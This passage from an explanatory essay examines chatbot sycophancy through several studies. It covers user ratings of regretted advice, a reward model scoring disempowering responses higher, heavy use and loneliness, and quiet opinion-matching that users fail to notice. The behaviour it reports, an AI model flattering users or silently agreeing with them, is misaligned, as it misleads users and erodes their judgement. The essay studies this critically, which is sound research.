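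Part of this contrast comes from the method. The classifier identified regretted actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret to a chatbot will naturally rate it badly. The data therefore can't show how people rated advice that harmed them without their noticing. The ratings also came from volunteers and covered whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so it doesn't arise only because people give more thumbs-up when they talk about relationships.

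A reward model can also learn to prefer disempowering responses. Researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such responses, then scored the results with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher and didn't reliably discourage disempowerment.

Acting on AI advice is common in some groups. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of those people (about 80, or 8% of the full sample) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Neither the survey nor a thumbs-up given on the day of the conversation would show whether those decisions were good.

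### Heavy use and well-being

The effects of daily chatbot use may build up too slowly to appear in ratings of single conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

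How much people chose to use the chatbot mattered more than which version they received. Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. If engagement were the measure of success, the heaviest users would score highest. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more.

But the researchers assigned the type of voice and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the other way around. A trial could test whether heavier use causes loneliness by encouraging a random half of the participants to use the chatbot less. Participants also weren't typical of people who seek out a companion. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they joined through a recruitment service and received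 $100 for completing the study. The study gives developers a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit, but it doesn't establish that heavy use does harm.

### Users who dislike flattery

The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two changed their opinions to match the user's and two didn't, and one of each pair also paid compliments. People became sceptical of the chatbot that did both. When a chatbot changed its opinions without paying compliments, people found the changes much harder to notice, and many found the chatbot more authentic.

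Training on ratings may therefore remove obvious flattery and leave quiet agreement in place. This would make the remaining problem harder to find.

People may trust a chatbot that gives both sides as much as one that agrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot that reinforced users' opinions with one that opposed them and one that was balanced. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that balance reduced trust. More than half of the people who talked with the opposing chatbot praised its reasoning, while others complained that it was rigid and inconsistent.

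Tone may explain some of the dislike of being challenged. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot that bluntly challenged people's choices made some of them resentful, and they called it "snarky" or "rude". One participant didn't mind hearing about better choices but was surprised by the chatbot's attitude. A more polite version avoided this but was less engaging. A low rating for a challenging response may therefore be a complaint about its wording, in which case developers would be wrong to conclude that users want agreement.

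Agreement can also be useful. Researchers at MIT suggest that people with little confidence or expertise might benefit from relying more on an agreeable AI, while people who already rely on it too much might not, but they have not yet tested this. The idea would apply most clearly to people who are right but hesitant. For example, Draft A's warmth would not harm a tenant who has correctly followed the procedure for withholding rent and wants to know if she has made a mistake.

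### Respecting what users prefer

Adults are entitled to decide what they want from a conversation, which is a moral argument for following their ratings even when researchers think another response would be better for them. If a woman prefers comfort to criticism after an argument with her sister, a company that gives her criticism for her own good replaces her judgement with its own.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Cheng and colleagues didn't show that people would have been better off apologising, and not everyone who talks about a relationship wants to learn something. Sharma, McCain and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, so an AI that imposes its values may disempower them, even with good intentions. They don't consider deferring to someone else harmful in itself, and they accept that the high ratings they found may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

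However, a rating may not express what the person wants. The tenant in the invented example gives Draft A five stars because she believes its advice is legal. But she wants to keep her home and have the heating repaired, and she would choose Draft B if she knew the law, so following her rating would go against her own wishes. The users who regretted their messages were also judging the advice by their own standards, not a researcher's. This objection is much weaker when the user knows all the relevant facts, as when someone shares a birthday poem and hopes for praise.

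Other people's interests also matter, and even a fully informed user's rating leaves out how the conversation affected them. For example, a friend who never receives an apology from the user doesn't get to rate the conversation.

Respect for individual preferences is also a weak argument for training one model on everyone's ratings. Someone who wants frank criticism may get flattery because most users rated it higher. Lee proposes letting users set how much a chatbot disagrees with them. A setting chosen in advance is probably better evidence of what a user wants than a thumbs-up given just after the chatbot has praised her, although some people would knowingly choose the praise.
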